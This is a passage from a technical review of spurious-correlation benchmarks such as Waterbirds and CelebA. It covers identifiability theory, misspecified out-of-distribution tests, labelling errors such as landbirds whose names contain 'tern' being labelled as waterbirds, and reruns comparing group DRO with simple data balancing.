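The main argument for using CelebA, which Sagawa and colleagues gave when they chose it, is that models learn associations with gender, and researchers need some record of gender to find out whether a model fails more often for one group. This argument supports collecting demographic information carefully, for example by asking people how they identify. It is a weaker defence of labels that an annotator assigned by looking at photographs of celebrities, particularly when the task is not useful in itself. Khani and Liang's experiment shows that researchers can run tests on the same photographs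 without the gender label. However, it used lipstick and earrings, which are closely associated with gender, so it does not avoid the issue entirely.

The label also matters for measurement because it records how a person looked to an annotator. A "blond man" in CelebA is someone the annotator saw as both blond and male. If the annotator was wrong or the correct label is unclear, the photograph may end up in the wrong group, and a few such errors could matter in a group as small as the blond men.

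### What a benchmark's author would have to specify

Theorists have proved that training data alone cannot identify the spurious feature, so benchmark designers have to specify it. To make the claim testable, they need to define the label without mentioning the feature, describe how the correct answer should change, if at all, when the feature changes, and state the range of data on which the model has to work. Because ignoring a feature can reduce accuracy, they should also say how large a loss on the other groups is acceptable.

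*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that could check such a claim. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that alters the correct answer and checks whether the prediction changes to match.

Waterbirds could support an invariance test with little extra work. Researchers would state that the species determines the label and that changing the background does not affect it. They could then paste each test bird onto both kinds of background and count how often the prediction changes. The standard score is less direct, because it compares waterbirds on land with different waterbirds on water. In MultiNLI, the negation words are necessary for determining the right answer, so an invariance test would penalize correct behaviour. A sensitivity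 test would suit it better, using pairs of examples in which adding or removing "not" changes the right answer.

For CelebA, the author would first have to define what it means to change the gender of a person in a photograph while leaving the hair as it is. Without that definition, the author could still require a classifier to recognize blond hair as accurately in men as in women. The existing group labels are enough to test this, but a model could meet the requirement while still using gender.

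## What theory says a test of spurious correlations must contain

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that training data alone cannot identify the spurious feature. They consider a training set that pools examples from several sources without recording the source of each example. One feature has the same relationship to the label in every source, while another feature's relationship to the label varies. A model should rely on the stable feature, but that feature cannot be identified from the pooled data.

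### Two explanations of the same data

Their example uses handwritten digits. Each image has a shape (0 or 1), a colour (red or green) and a label (0 or 1). If one colour counts as 0 and the other as 1, each feature either matches the label or does not. The training examples divide as follows:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
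| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares. In one, the shape causes the label, with a 25% error rate, and the label then influences the colour. In the other, the colour causes the label, with a 15% error rate, and the label then influences the shape. The table below gives the percentage of examples in which each feature matches the label.

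| Process | Feature | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled training data | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape causes the label | Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Shape causes the label | Colour | 80 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Colour causes the label | Shape | 80 | 70 | 75 | 10 |
| Colour causes the label | Colour | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The pooled percentages do not differ between the two processes. In both, shape and colour are independent once the label is known, so all four shares in the first table are the same under both processes. The most accurate rule for the pooled data is to predict the label from colour alone, which is right 85% of the time. In the new source, that rule is still right 85% of the time if colour causes the label, but only 10% of the time if shape does.

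Lin and colleagues generalize the example in a theorem. They define the stable features as the direct causes of the label and assume that the input contains both stable and spurious features, possibly mixed together but with no information lost. They prove that for any process that generates data this way, another process generates the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different stable features, including some that were spurious in the original. Collecting more data from the same distribution does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the distribution perfectly.

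They tested several methods on a version of the digits for each process. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which a single classifier is best in every source, so it needs the source of each example. Environment inference (EIIL) estimates the sources from the behaviour of an ordinary model. Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong. The figures are accuracies on the new source, in per cent.

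| Method | Knows the sources | Shape causes the label | Colour causes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |

Environment inference has a built-in bias towards shape, so it appears to work when shape is the stable feature, as in the usual version of this test, and to do harm when colour is. The theorem implies that a method can still succeed on a particular dataset, but that its success depends on an assumption about the data. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state that assumption. *Just Train Twice*, for example, assumes that the ordinary model it trains first relies heavily on the spurious feature.

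### How a benchmark supplies the missing decision

Group labels are one way to supply the information that the training data lack. Suppose the designer of the digit test groups the examples by label and colour. A classifier that follows the shape is right 75% of the time in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is 75%. A classifier that follows the colour is wrong on every example whose colour does not match the label, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. If the designer groups the same images by label and shape instead, the colour classifier scores 85% and the shape classifier scores zero, which reverses the ranking of the same two classifiers.

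The same ambiguity exists in Waterbirds. Apart from labelling errors, the bird matches the label in every training image. But the same training set could arise if the scene determined the label, with occasional errors, and someone then picked a bird to match the label. In that case, the background would be the stable feature. We know that Waterbirds was not made this way because Sagawa and colleagues described how they built it. They used that knowledge when they formed the groups from backgrounds and balanced the backgrounds in the test set.

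Other kinds of outside information can also work. Lin and colleagues propose inferring the sources from a variable such as the time or place at which each example was recorded, and they derive conditions that guarantee this finds the stable features. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies edits that change a suspected shortcut but preserve the label, such as replacing a background. A person or a program must judge whether each edit preserved the label. Alavi can bound a model's error on the kinds of edit tried, but not on groups in which a shortcut predicts the wrong label. Alavi argues that no method based on observation alone could bound the error on those groups, because two causal models that fit the same data can differ on every one of them.

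A benchmark's designer has to name the spurious feature and also include examples on which relying on it hurts performance. A second line of theory examines when a test includes such examples.

### Accuracy on the line

This work comes from domain generalization, the study of how models perform on data from sources they were not trained on. Researchers compare a model's accuracy on new examples from the training sources (in-distribution accuracy) with its accuracy on examples from other sources (out-of-distribution accuracy). If models often relied on spurious features, some should gain in-distribution accuracy while losing out-of-distribution accuracy.

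Two common findings seem to contradict this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets, and compared nine algorithms on it. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results on all seven. The other finding, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, credit to Miller and colleagues, is that the two accuracies have a strong linear relationship on several benchmarks. Miller and colleagues called this "accuracy on the line". In its formal version, there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that

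$$
\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f,
$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out differences between accuracies close to 0 or 100%. With a positive slope, the model that does best on familiar data also does best on unfamiliar data.

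Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test sets lack the kind of shift that would make a spurious feature harmful, and they call such tests misspecified. They dispute some researchers' conclusion that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In a related diagnosis, *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label changes, from diversity shift, where the test data contain features absent from training, and notes that most earlier work used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

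### When a shift makes the shortcut harmful

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states in words that the spurious correlation must either reverse out of distribution or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio there.

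A small model shows where this requirement comes from. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is $x_c = \mu y$ plus random noise. The spurious feature is $x_s = \nu y$ plus noise in training and $\nu' y$ plus noise in the test. All the noise is independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\nu'$ are signal-to-noise ratios. A classifier predicts the sign of $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, with positive weights. Its test accuracy is

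$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_c\,\mu + w_s\,\nu'}{\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2}}\right),
$$

while a classifier that uses only the core feature has accuracy $\Phi(\mu)$. Comparing the two shows that relying on the spurious feature lowers test accuracy exactly when

$$
\nu' \;<\; \mu\,\frac{\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2} - w_c}{w_s}.
$$

The right-hand side is always positive, so a reversed correlation, with $\nu'$ below zero, always does harm. A correlation that keeps its direction does harm only if it has become weak enough, because the classifier is then adding mostly noise to its evidence from the core feature.

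For example, if $\mu = 1$ and $\nu = 2$, the spurious feature is the stronger signal in training. The best weights for the training data are then $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 2$, and the threshold is about 0.62.

| Spurious signal in the test ($\nu'$) | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using the core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no change) | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 (half as strong) | 91.0% | 84.1% |
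| 0 (no correlation) | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| −2 (reversed) | 9.0% | 84.1% |

When the correlation is half as strong in the test data as in training, the two differ in distribution, but the classifier that uses the spurious feature still scores higher than the one that ignores it. A researcher who ranked methods on this test would prefer the one that relies on the spurious feature.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They trained one linear regression on a causal feature alone and another on that feature plus several non-causal ones. The model with all the features did better when the non-causal features kept their relationship to the outcome, and the causal model did better when that relationship reversed. They add that this relationship hardly changes in the datasets Nastl and Hardt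 used in 2024 to study whether causal features generalize better. This supports the argument about misspecified tests, since a causal model has no advantage on such data.

Coloured MNIST, the usual version of the digit test, does include a reversal. Colour usually agrees with the label in two of its three domains and usually disagrees in the third. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), standard methods keep high accuracy when tested on either of the first two domains but do poorly on the third. Adding a domain in which colour agreed with the label left a large gap between the worst domain and the typical one, while adding one in which colour disagreed closed most of that gap. Averaging over the domains would obscure this difference. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the misspecification paper, recommends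 against averaging results across datasets.

### Which benchmarks meet the condition

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined CivilComments and image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital. Most of the leading datasets showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification, and only a few were well specified. They recommend looking for natural interventions for future tests. These are events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without any action by the researcher.

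The Waterbirds test set is balanced, which is the case $\nu' = 0$ in the model above, so relying on the background should lower even the unweighted average accuracy. CelebA's test set fails the condition when scored by average accuracy, because gender predicts hair colour there almost as well as in training.

Whether CelebA contains the necessary shift depends on the metric as well as the photographs. Worst-group accuracy changes the result because gender always predicts the wrong label among blond men, so the correlation is in effect reversed for this group. The original results fit this account, since group DRO slightly lowered average accuracy on CelebA but greatly raised worst-group accuracy.

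### Other explanations for a positive trend

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so a positive trend would be evidence of a misspecified test. The formal definition of accuracy on the line requires the relationship to hold for every possible model, but researchers can only compute a correlation across the models they have trained, and that correlation depends on how those models differ.

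Suppose the models differ only in how much weight they put on the spurious feature. In the numerical case above, raising $w_s$ from 0 to 2 while $w_c$ stays at 1 increases in-distribution accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7%. If the correlation reverses in the test, the same change lowers out-of-distribution accuracy from 84.1% to 9.0%, so the trend between the two accuracies is negative, as predicted.

Now suppose the models differ in how well they recognize the core feature, perhaps because some had better pretraining. Raising $\mu$ from 1 to 2, with the best training weights in each case, increases in-distribution accuracy from 98.7% to 99.8% and accuracy under the reversed correlation from 9.0% to 50.0%. The trend is positive, yet the shift is as harmful as before, since a classifier that used only the better core feature would reach 97.7% under the reversed correlation. A well-specified test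 can therefore show a positive trend across a particular set of models.

It is also possible that none of the models rely much on the spurious feature. Accuracy in both settings would then depend on the core feature, and the two accuracies would rise together whatever happened to the spurious correlation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a reason not to assume this. They found that training linear classifiers by gradient descent can lead them to use the spurious feature even on easy tasks, where one would expect a model to succeed without it. This result shows only that such reliance can occur, so how much a given network relies on the feature still has to be measured.

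Label noise affects the trend too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) mislabelled some of the digits in coloured MNIST and compared models at different rates of mislabelling. The positive relationship between the two accuracies weakened as more labels were wrong. They found the same effect in other synthetic and real datasets that combined noisy data with irrelevant features. The absence of a line can therefore be partly due to wrong labels, so it is not reliable evidence of a good test either.

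A more direct check is to score a rule that can use only the spurious feature. If the rule does well on the test, the test cannot detect a model's reliance on that feature. Waterbirds passes this check because a rule based on the background is right on only half of the test images. The check needs no assumption about how a collection of networks varies, but it requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, which is often impossible for hospital scans or photographs from different cameras.

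### Subsets on which the trend reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts without naming the spurious feature. They suspected that a test set with a positive trend overall might contain many examples on which the trend runs the other way. Their method, OODSelect, has these steps:

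1. Train hundreds or thousands of networks on the same training data, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the settings.
2. Measure each network's in-distribution accuracy, and record which out-of-distribution examples it classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and give each out-of-distribution example a selection weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights $\mathbf{s}$ by gradient descent to minimize

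$$
\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_1\big)^2 .
$$

4. Compute the correlation again on networks that played no part in the selection.

The first term is the correlation, across networks, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. The second, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the subset close to the chosen size. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest subsets that met this criterion were:

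| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumours in tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumours in tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
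| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

A search for a negative correlation may find one by chance, and testing the subsets on separate networks guards against this. The reversal also persisted when the separate networks had different architectures from those used to select the subsets, although its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The images that networks most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest images.

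Showing that spurious features cause the reversals is harder. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with the animal centred in daylight. Of the patients in the selected X-rays, 68% are in a category of pleural disease, compared with 61% in the full set, and the mix of sex and race also differs. These differences don't identify the feature that misleads the networks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also used language and vision models to generate descriptions of the subsets, but the results were inconsistent. For example, the models suggested the phrase "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs.

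Wrong labels could produce some of the same pattern, because a better network is more likely to recognize what a mislabeled image really shows and so be marked wrong. The comparison with the most misclassified examples does not fully exclude this, since images that nearly every network gets wrong cannot produce much of a trend in either direction. The subset sizes can also mislead. The correlation uses average accuracy over the whole subset, so a minority of images with a strong reverse trend can outweigh many with no trend. The figure of 77% therefore does not mean that better networks do worse on each of those 55,000 X-rays.

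The reversal also depends on the networks' training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, without further training on these datasets. The models' accuracies on the in-distribution examples and the selected ones were positively correlated, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. They do not regard this as evidence of robustness. The models may have been trained on neither set of examples, or on both if their training data included these public datasets.

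They also address an objection, which they attribute to Wenzel and colleagues (2022), that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on the test set as a whole. They reply that a link between occupation and gender may hold in both training and test data and still lower accuracy for the people who do not fit it. CelebA has the same structure, and worst-group accuracy reveals the failure on blond men because Sagawa and colleagues chose in advance to use gender in defining the groups. If a model also relied on lighting or image quality, its errors could be spread across all four groups, and worst-group accuracy would not separate them.

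## What inspection of the images and labels found

Some photographs labelled "waterbird" in Waterbirds show landbirds, and some backgrounds contained birds before Sagawa and colleagues pasted another onto them. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported both faults after using the dataset to test a mitigation method. It attributed the wrong labels to similar species names, but did not list the species or count the images. In CelebA, the main difficulty is that people often disagree about who is blond.

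### Landbirds labelled as waterbirds

Alavi traces the wrong labels to the script that builds Waterbirds. It labels a species as a waterbird if the species name contains "gull", "pelican", "tern" or another name from a list of waterbirds, even as part of a longer word. "Western" contains "tern", so the script labels the Western Meadowlark, a grassland songbird, and the Western Wood-Pewee, a small flycatcher, as waterbirds.

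Alavi names only these two species, but "Eastern" also contains "tern", and CUB includes the Eastern Towhee, a large sparrow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists it as a third mislabelled species. The image counts are consistent with this. Waterbirds contains 2,663 images labelled "waterbird" across its training, validation and test sets. Alavi built a new dataset from the same photographs, matching only whole words, and obtained 2,483 waterbird images. The difference of 180 works out to 60 images for each of three species, close to CUB's average of 59 per species.

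Other researchers have copied the error. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes a task of telling 36 seabirds from 36 landbirds, but lists the meadowlark, the wood-pewee and the towhee as seabirds. A table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks all three as "water", although it marks the Green-tailed Towhee as "land".

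None of these papers reports the number of mislabelled images in each group, but it can be estimated from how Sagawa and colleagues split the data and chose the backgrounds. The script treated the mislabelled birds as waterbirds, so about 95% of those in the training set should have water backgrounds, as should about half of those in the validation and test sets. The true numbers may differ by a few images.

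| Set | Background | Images labelled "waterbird" | Estimated landbirds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Land | 56 | 4 |
| Training | Water | 1,057 | 68 |
| Validation | Land | 133 | 9 |
| Validation | Water | 133 | 9 |
| Test | Land | 642 | 45 |
| Test | Water | 642 | 45 |

### How the wrong labels affect the score

Suppose a test image shows a Western Meadowlark on land, mislabeled as a waterbird. A model that recognizes the bird predicts "landbird", which is correct but counts as an error on waterbirds on land. Researchers interpret errors in that group as a sign that the model relies on the background. If the meadowlark is on water, the "landbird" prediction is still scored as wrong, while a model that uses only the background predicts "waterbird" and is scored as correct.

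A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on each of the two waterbird groups. The best published worst-group accuracies are close to this figure. Group DRO originally reached 91.4%, and last-layer retraining reached 92.9%. At this level, a difference of a point or two between methods could come from how they classify three species of landbird.

A trained network can exceed 93% by learning the labeling mistake. Its training set contains about 72 images of the same three species with the same wrong label, so it can learn to classify a meadowlark as a waterbird, which the test counts as correct. A model used without training on Waterbirds can't learn this mistake. Some vision-language models, for example, can classify a bird by comparing the photograph with written descriptions of the two classes. If such a model classifies the birds correctly, the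 wrong labels lower its score by up to 7 points, which makes a comparison with trained networks unfair.

The wrong labels also strengthen the shortcut during training. The training set has 184 correctly labelled landbirds on water and about 68 meadowlarks, wood-pewees and towhees on water that are mislabelled "waterbird". About 27% of the training images of landbirds on water therefore have a label that matches the background instead of the bird. To fit these images, a network has to classify some landbirds as waterbirds, and the water background is an easy cue for doing so.

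Another problem is that some backgrounds contain birds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe images labelled "landbird" that show both a landbird and a waterbird. If a model answers "waterbird" for such an image, it might have recognized the second bird or relied on the water, and the score does not show which. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed these images by hand but do not say how many they found, so the size of the problem is unknown. Landbirds on water are probably the most affected group, because waterbirds seem more likely to appear in pictures of lakes and oceans than of forests.

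### Results on corrected data

After making both corrections, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained networks on the new version of Waterbirds. Their method, MaskTune, first trains a network normally. It then covers the parts of each training image that most influenced the network's prediction and trains for one more pass over the covered images, so that the network has to use other features.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
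|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 94.4% |

They compare the 80.8% for ordinary training with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues first published for the usual settings, and attribute the increase to the two corrections. Correcting the test labels could account for only a small part of it. An accuracy of 60% on the 642 test images labelled as waterbirds on land means about 385 correct answers. Even if all 45 mislabelled birds were among the errors, removing them would raise the accuracy only to 385 out of 597, or 64.5%.

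Differences in training probably explain much of the rest. Scores from ordinary training depend partly on tuning, and other groups obtained much higher ones on the uncorrected data. Liu and colleagues reported 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues started from networks that scored 74.9%. By the same calculation, correcting the test labels could raise these scores to at most 78.1% and 80.5%. Compared with these results, the corrected data add about 6 to 8 points instead of 20.

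Average accuracy was 94.0% on the corrected data but 97.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison, which is further evidence that the conditions differed. Cleaner labels should not make a network less accurate, so the two teams probably used different training settings or different ways of averaging.

Correcting the labels but keeping the composite images also weakens the correlation between bird and background. About 68 training images move into the group of landbirds on water, which grows from 184 to about 252. The corrected dataset is therefore cleaner but also a somewhat easier test. Rebuilding the composites with the right labels would keep the correlation at 95%.

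Jo and colleagues provide a second check. They corrected the labels of the original dataset but did not remove any images that contained extra birds. They examined the labels because group DRO had scored higher on a version of Waterbirds with a harder test group than on the original. The harder version left out the mislabelled species. After they corrected the labels, the original was the easier of the two. The table below shows their worst-group accuracies. Their own method extends group DRO to also allow for variation within each group.

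| Method | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 95.1% |

The increases of 3.5 and 4.3 points are smaller than the 7 points by which the wrong labels could lower the scores. One likely reason is that the networks had learned to classify some of the mislabelled birds as waterbirds. If group DRO's network had classified 94.1% of the real waterbirds correctly and none of the mislabelled birds as waterbirds, it would have scored about 87.5% on the original labels, but it scored 90.6%. This comparison assumes that the network recognized real waterbirds equally well before and after the correction, but retraining may have changed that.

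The two teams' results for group DRO on corrected data differ by 4.8 points, more than Jo and colleagues gained from the correction. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' figure has a margin of 3.1 points either way across runs. Training settings and chance can therefore affect results as much as the wrong labels do.

Group DRO still does better than ordinary training after the labels are corrected. Its lead is 8.5 points in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' experiment, compared with 27.7 points in the original study. Most of that change probably comes from stronger ordinary training. But scores on the corrected labels are not comparable with scores on the original labels, and mixing them could overstate a method's performance by several points.

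### How reliable CelebA's hair-colour labels are

CelebA's creators said that a professional labelling company had assigned the attributes, but they did not describe the procedure or estimate its accuracy. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) examined the labels in three ways.

They first had two annotators independently label 1,000 randomly chosen images for all 40 attributes. Then they used a face-recognition program to search CelebA for duplicates, which are copies of the same photograph with small edits such as a change in brightness. They discarded by hand any pair that was merely similar, which left 5,068 pairs that should have identical labels. Finally, they estimated error rates for only the 12 attributes on which the first two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each of these, two people agreed on the right label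 for at least 500 images originally labeled as having the attribute and at least 500 labeled as lacking it.

| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 images) | Duplicates had different labels (of 5,068 pairs) | Error rate of "yes" labels | Error rate of "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
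| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Blond hair did not reach the 95% threshold, so this audit has no error rate for the attribute that the benchmark uses as its label. The annotators disagreed on about 10% of the images. This is worse than it sounds, because most people in CelebA are not blond and two annotators would often agree by chance. If each had marked images as blond at random, at CelebA's rate of about 15%, they would have disagreed on about 25% of the images, so their actual disagreement was 40% of the chance level. However, they saw only cropped faces, which may have hidden some of the hair.

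This experiment measures how ambiguous the word "blond" is, while comparing duplicate images tests CelebA's own labels. Hair colour labels differed in 2.2% of the duplicate pairs, but disagreement was more common for images labelled blond. Of the 1,606 such images in the pairs, 112 (7.0%) had a duplicate labelled not blond, whereas 1.3% of the images labelled not blond had a duplicate labelled blond. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since brown hair can look blond in a brighter copy. However, comparing duplicates misses any mistake that the labellers made on both copies.

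Broader audits provide less evidence about the hair-colour labels. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of all images have one or more wrong labels, and concludes that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification. But each image has 40 labels, so if errors were independent and equally common for every attribute, an error rate of 1% per label would affect a third of the images. The hair-colour labels could therefore still be fairly accurate.

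*MAAD-Face* (2020) reports a check in which three people judged 50 images with and 50 without each attribute. By their judgments, CelebA's labels were 85% accurate overall. The paper describes such figures as subjective and only indicative. Attributes on which people hardly agree, such as a pointed nose, also lower the average.

The same paper has a more encouraging result for hair colour. It used a network trained mainly on CelebA's labels to label a different collection of photographs, and kept only the labels the network assigned with high confidence. The three judges agreed with all 100 of the blond-hair labels they checked. This suggests that CelebA's labels reflect a notion of "blond" that people share, and that the disagreements concern borderline cases.

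### Errors among the blond men

Borderline cases matter most among the blond men, because a classifier's accuracy on them usually determines its score. The test set has only 180 of them, so each image changes that accuracy by more than half a percentage point. If the labellers had wrongly marked 1% of the roughly 7,500 dark-haired men as blond, about 75 of the 180 men labelled blond would not be blond. Neither the duplicates nor the annotators' disagreements show how often this happened, because Wu and colleagues report hair colour for men and women together.

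Errors in the gender label could also affect the blond male group. Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of the images labelled male were mislabelled. If these errors were equally common for all hair colours, about 8 of the 180 images labelled as blond men would show women. But women are blond much more often than men are, so if labellers were equally likely to mistake women of any hair colour for men, about 65 of the 180 could show women. Both numbers are rough because the 4.2% rate comes from only 21 errors in 500 images.

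The two kinds of labelling error change the measured accuracy on blond men in opposite directions. A dark-haired man labelled blond lowers it, because a classifier that correctly identifies his hair as dark is marked wrong and appears to rely on gender. A blond woman labelled male raises it, because networks usually recognize blond hair in women.

Group DRO's results limit how many of the hair-colour labels can be random mistakes. The network it trained matched the labels on at least 88.9% of the images in every group, including the blond men. If 75 of the 180 images labelled as blond men had shown dark-haired men chosen at random, the network would have classified most of those 75 as non-blond, and its accuracy on the group would have been far lower. Random errors therefore cannot explain why ordinary training reached only about 47% accuracy on this group.

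Systematic errors are harder to rule out because a network can learn them, as it can with the meadowlarks. If the labellers called light brown hair blond more readily in men than in women, a network trained on their labels could learn to do the same and score well. It would have to use gender to match the labels, which the benchmark is supposed to penalize.

Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, and trained a more accurate model on the corrected labels. A similar correction for blond hair could begin with the 180 test images labelled as blond men, which several people could relabel in an afternoon. That would identify images that don't belong in the group, but finding blond men whom the labellers missed would require searching the other 7,535 images of men.

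## What reruns of the methods under equal conditions found

A published worst-group accuracy depends on the method, but also on how many settings the researchers tried, how they chose among them, which group labels they had and which network they started from. Comparisons between papers often don't hold these other factors constant. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues list the group DRO scores that Sagawa and colleagues had published for Waterbirds and CelebA. Several teams have since retrained many methods under a single procedure.

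### Simple balancing compared with specialized methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared ordinary training, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four ways of balancing the data: upweighting by class or by group, and subsampling by class or by group. Upweighting draws training examples so that each class or group appears equally often. Subsampling discards examples until each class or group is as small as the smallest.

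They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and trained each combination five times. The settings included the learning rate, the penalty on large parameter values and the batch size (the number of examples per training step). They kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Every method therefore used group labels for selection, even if it ignored them in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set, in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

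| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 |
| Upweighting classes | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| Upweighting groups | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
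| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

When rerun under equal conditions, group DRO beat ordinary training by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA, compared with 27.7 and 41.1 in the original study. The gap shrank mostly because ordinary training scored higher. A statistical test showed no significant difference on either image dataset among the methods that used group labels in training, or among those that did not.

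Subsampling the groups did about as well as group DRO, even though subsampling used very little of the data. By the group counts, it keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods don't make good use of all the data. They also asked whether the benchmarks represent a real problem.

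MultiNLI was an exception, with group DRO reaching 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Few MultiNLI sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because it discards most of the data or, with early stopping, leaves much of it unseen. Group DRO may therefore have an advantage on some data, though none appeared on the two image benchmarks.

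### The effect of the search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Change is Hard*, with 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained the best one with three random seeds. They released the code as SubpopBench, and Bell and colleagues later used results from it to compare the benchmarks themselves.

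They repeated this with different amounts of group information. When both the training and validation sets had group labels, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so these scores are the best a method could do within the search, not fair estimates of its performance on new data. When only the validation set had group labels, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on that set. When neither set had them, they used accuracy on the worst class. Without group labels in training, methods that normally use groups used classes instead.

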